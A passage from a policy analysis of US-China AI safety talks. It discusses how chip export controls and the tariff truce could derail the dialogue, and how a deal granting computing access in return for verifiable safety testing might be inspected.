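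Americans could also use the talks as cover. George Chen, a partner at the consulting firm The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that China sees Washington's wish to widen its lead as the main problem. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead. That statement makes it harder to convince Chinese officials that safety is the American priority.

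Finally, either government could threaten to stop the safety talks unless it gets something else. Politics has ended such contact before. American and Soviet reactor engineers stopped meeting after the invasion of Afghanistan, and China cut off contact with the American weapons laboratories after the Cox report. Keeping chip controls out of the AI talks is meant to prevent this, and in November it seemed to work. After spying allegations connected with Nvidia led to calls for tighter controls, a Bloomberg columnist wrote that hopes for AI safety cooperation were finished, but MacCarthy expected the dialogue to survive. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen, despite the new chip restrictions.

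That is only one meeting, and the AI talks are not fully separate from trade. The same senior officials, Bessent and He Lifeng, handle both, and in September the leaders extended their tariff truce by only two months. If the truce collapses, the AI talks could easily stop too.

### Access in return for safe practice

Keeping the subjects separate also has a drawback, because the United States can't offer computing power in exchange for better safety if it refuses to discuss computing power. The European Union, by contrast, restores access to banned airlines if they improve their safety.

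Neither government appears to have proposed such a deal for AI. The closest proposal, in *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, is to rent computing power to Chinese companies under supervision. It would set conditions on what customers do with the chips but would not require them to test their models or publish a safety framework. MacCarthy and a co-author have argued for relaxing the chip controls and cooperating on AI risks, without making one depend on the other.

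A conditional offer would need a standard that a company could clearly pass or fail, and a way to check. Suppose the condition was that a company must test each model for help with biological weapons before releasing it. An inspector would have to confirm three claims:

- The company tested the same model that it released. This is easy for an open-weight model, because the inspector can compare a digital fingerprint of the tested file with one of the public file.
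- It reported the results honestly. The inspector could repeat the tests, but would need access to the model if the company kept it closed.
- The tests were good enough. To judge this, the inspector would need to know about elicitation and biological weapons, which are among the hardest subjects for rivals to share.

Even then, the company might be using a more powerful model internally that it never declared. To catch that, inspectors would need to know how much computing power the company used and for what. The methods for verifying this, which Bucknall and colleagues describe as still at an early stage, would have to resist physical tampering. Inspectors might also learn about a data center's defenses. One precedent for limiting what they see is the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution.

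The offer would also have to be credible. The European Union gains nothing by keeping a safe airline out, so an airline has reason to believe that it can get off the list. The United States restricts chips mainly to stay ahead of China, and would still want to even if every Chinese model were safe. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. A credible offer would therefore have to be too small to threaten that lead. One example is rented computing time for safety tests, which the owner could cut off if the customer used it for anything else.

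China may soon lose interest in even a generous offer. MacCarthy argues that Beijing would rather use weaker chips for a while than depend permanently on a supplier that can cut it off. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because China was trying to build its own, though he thought the country was probably many years behind.
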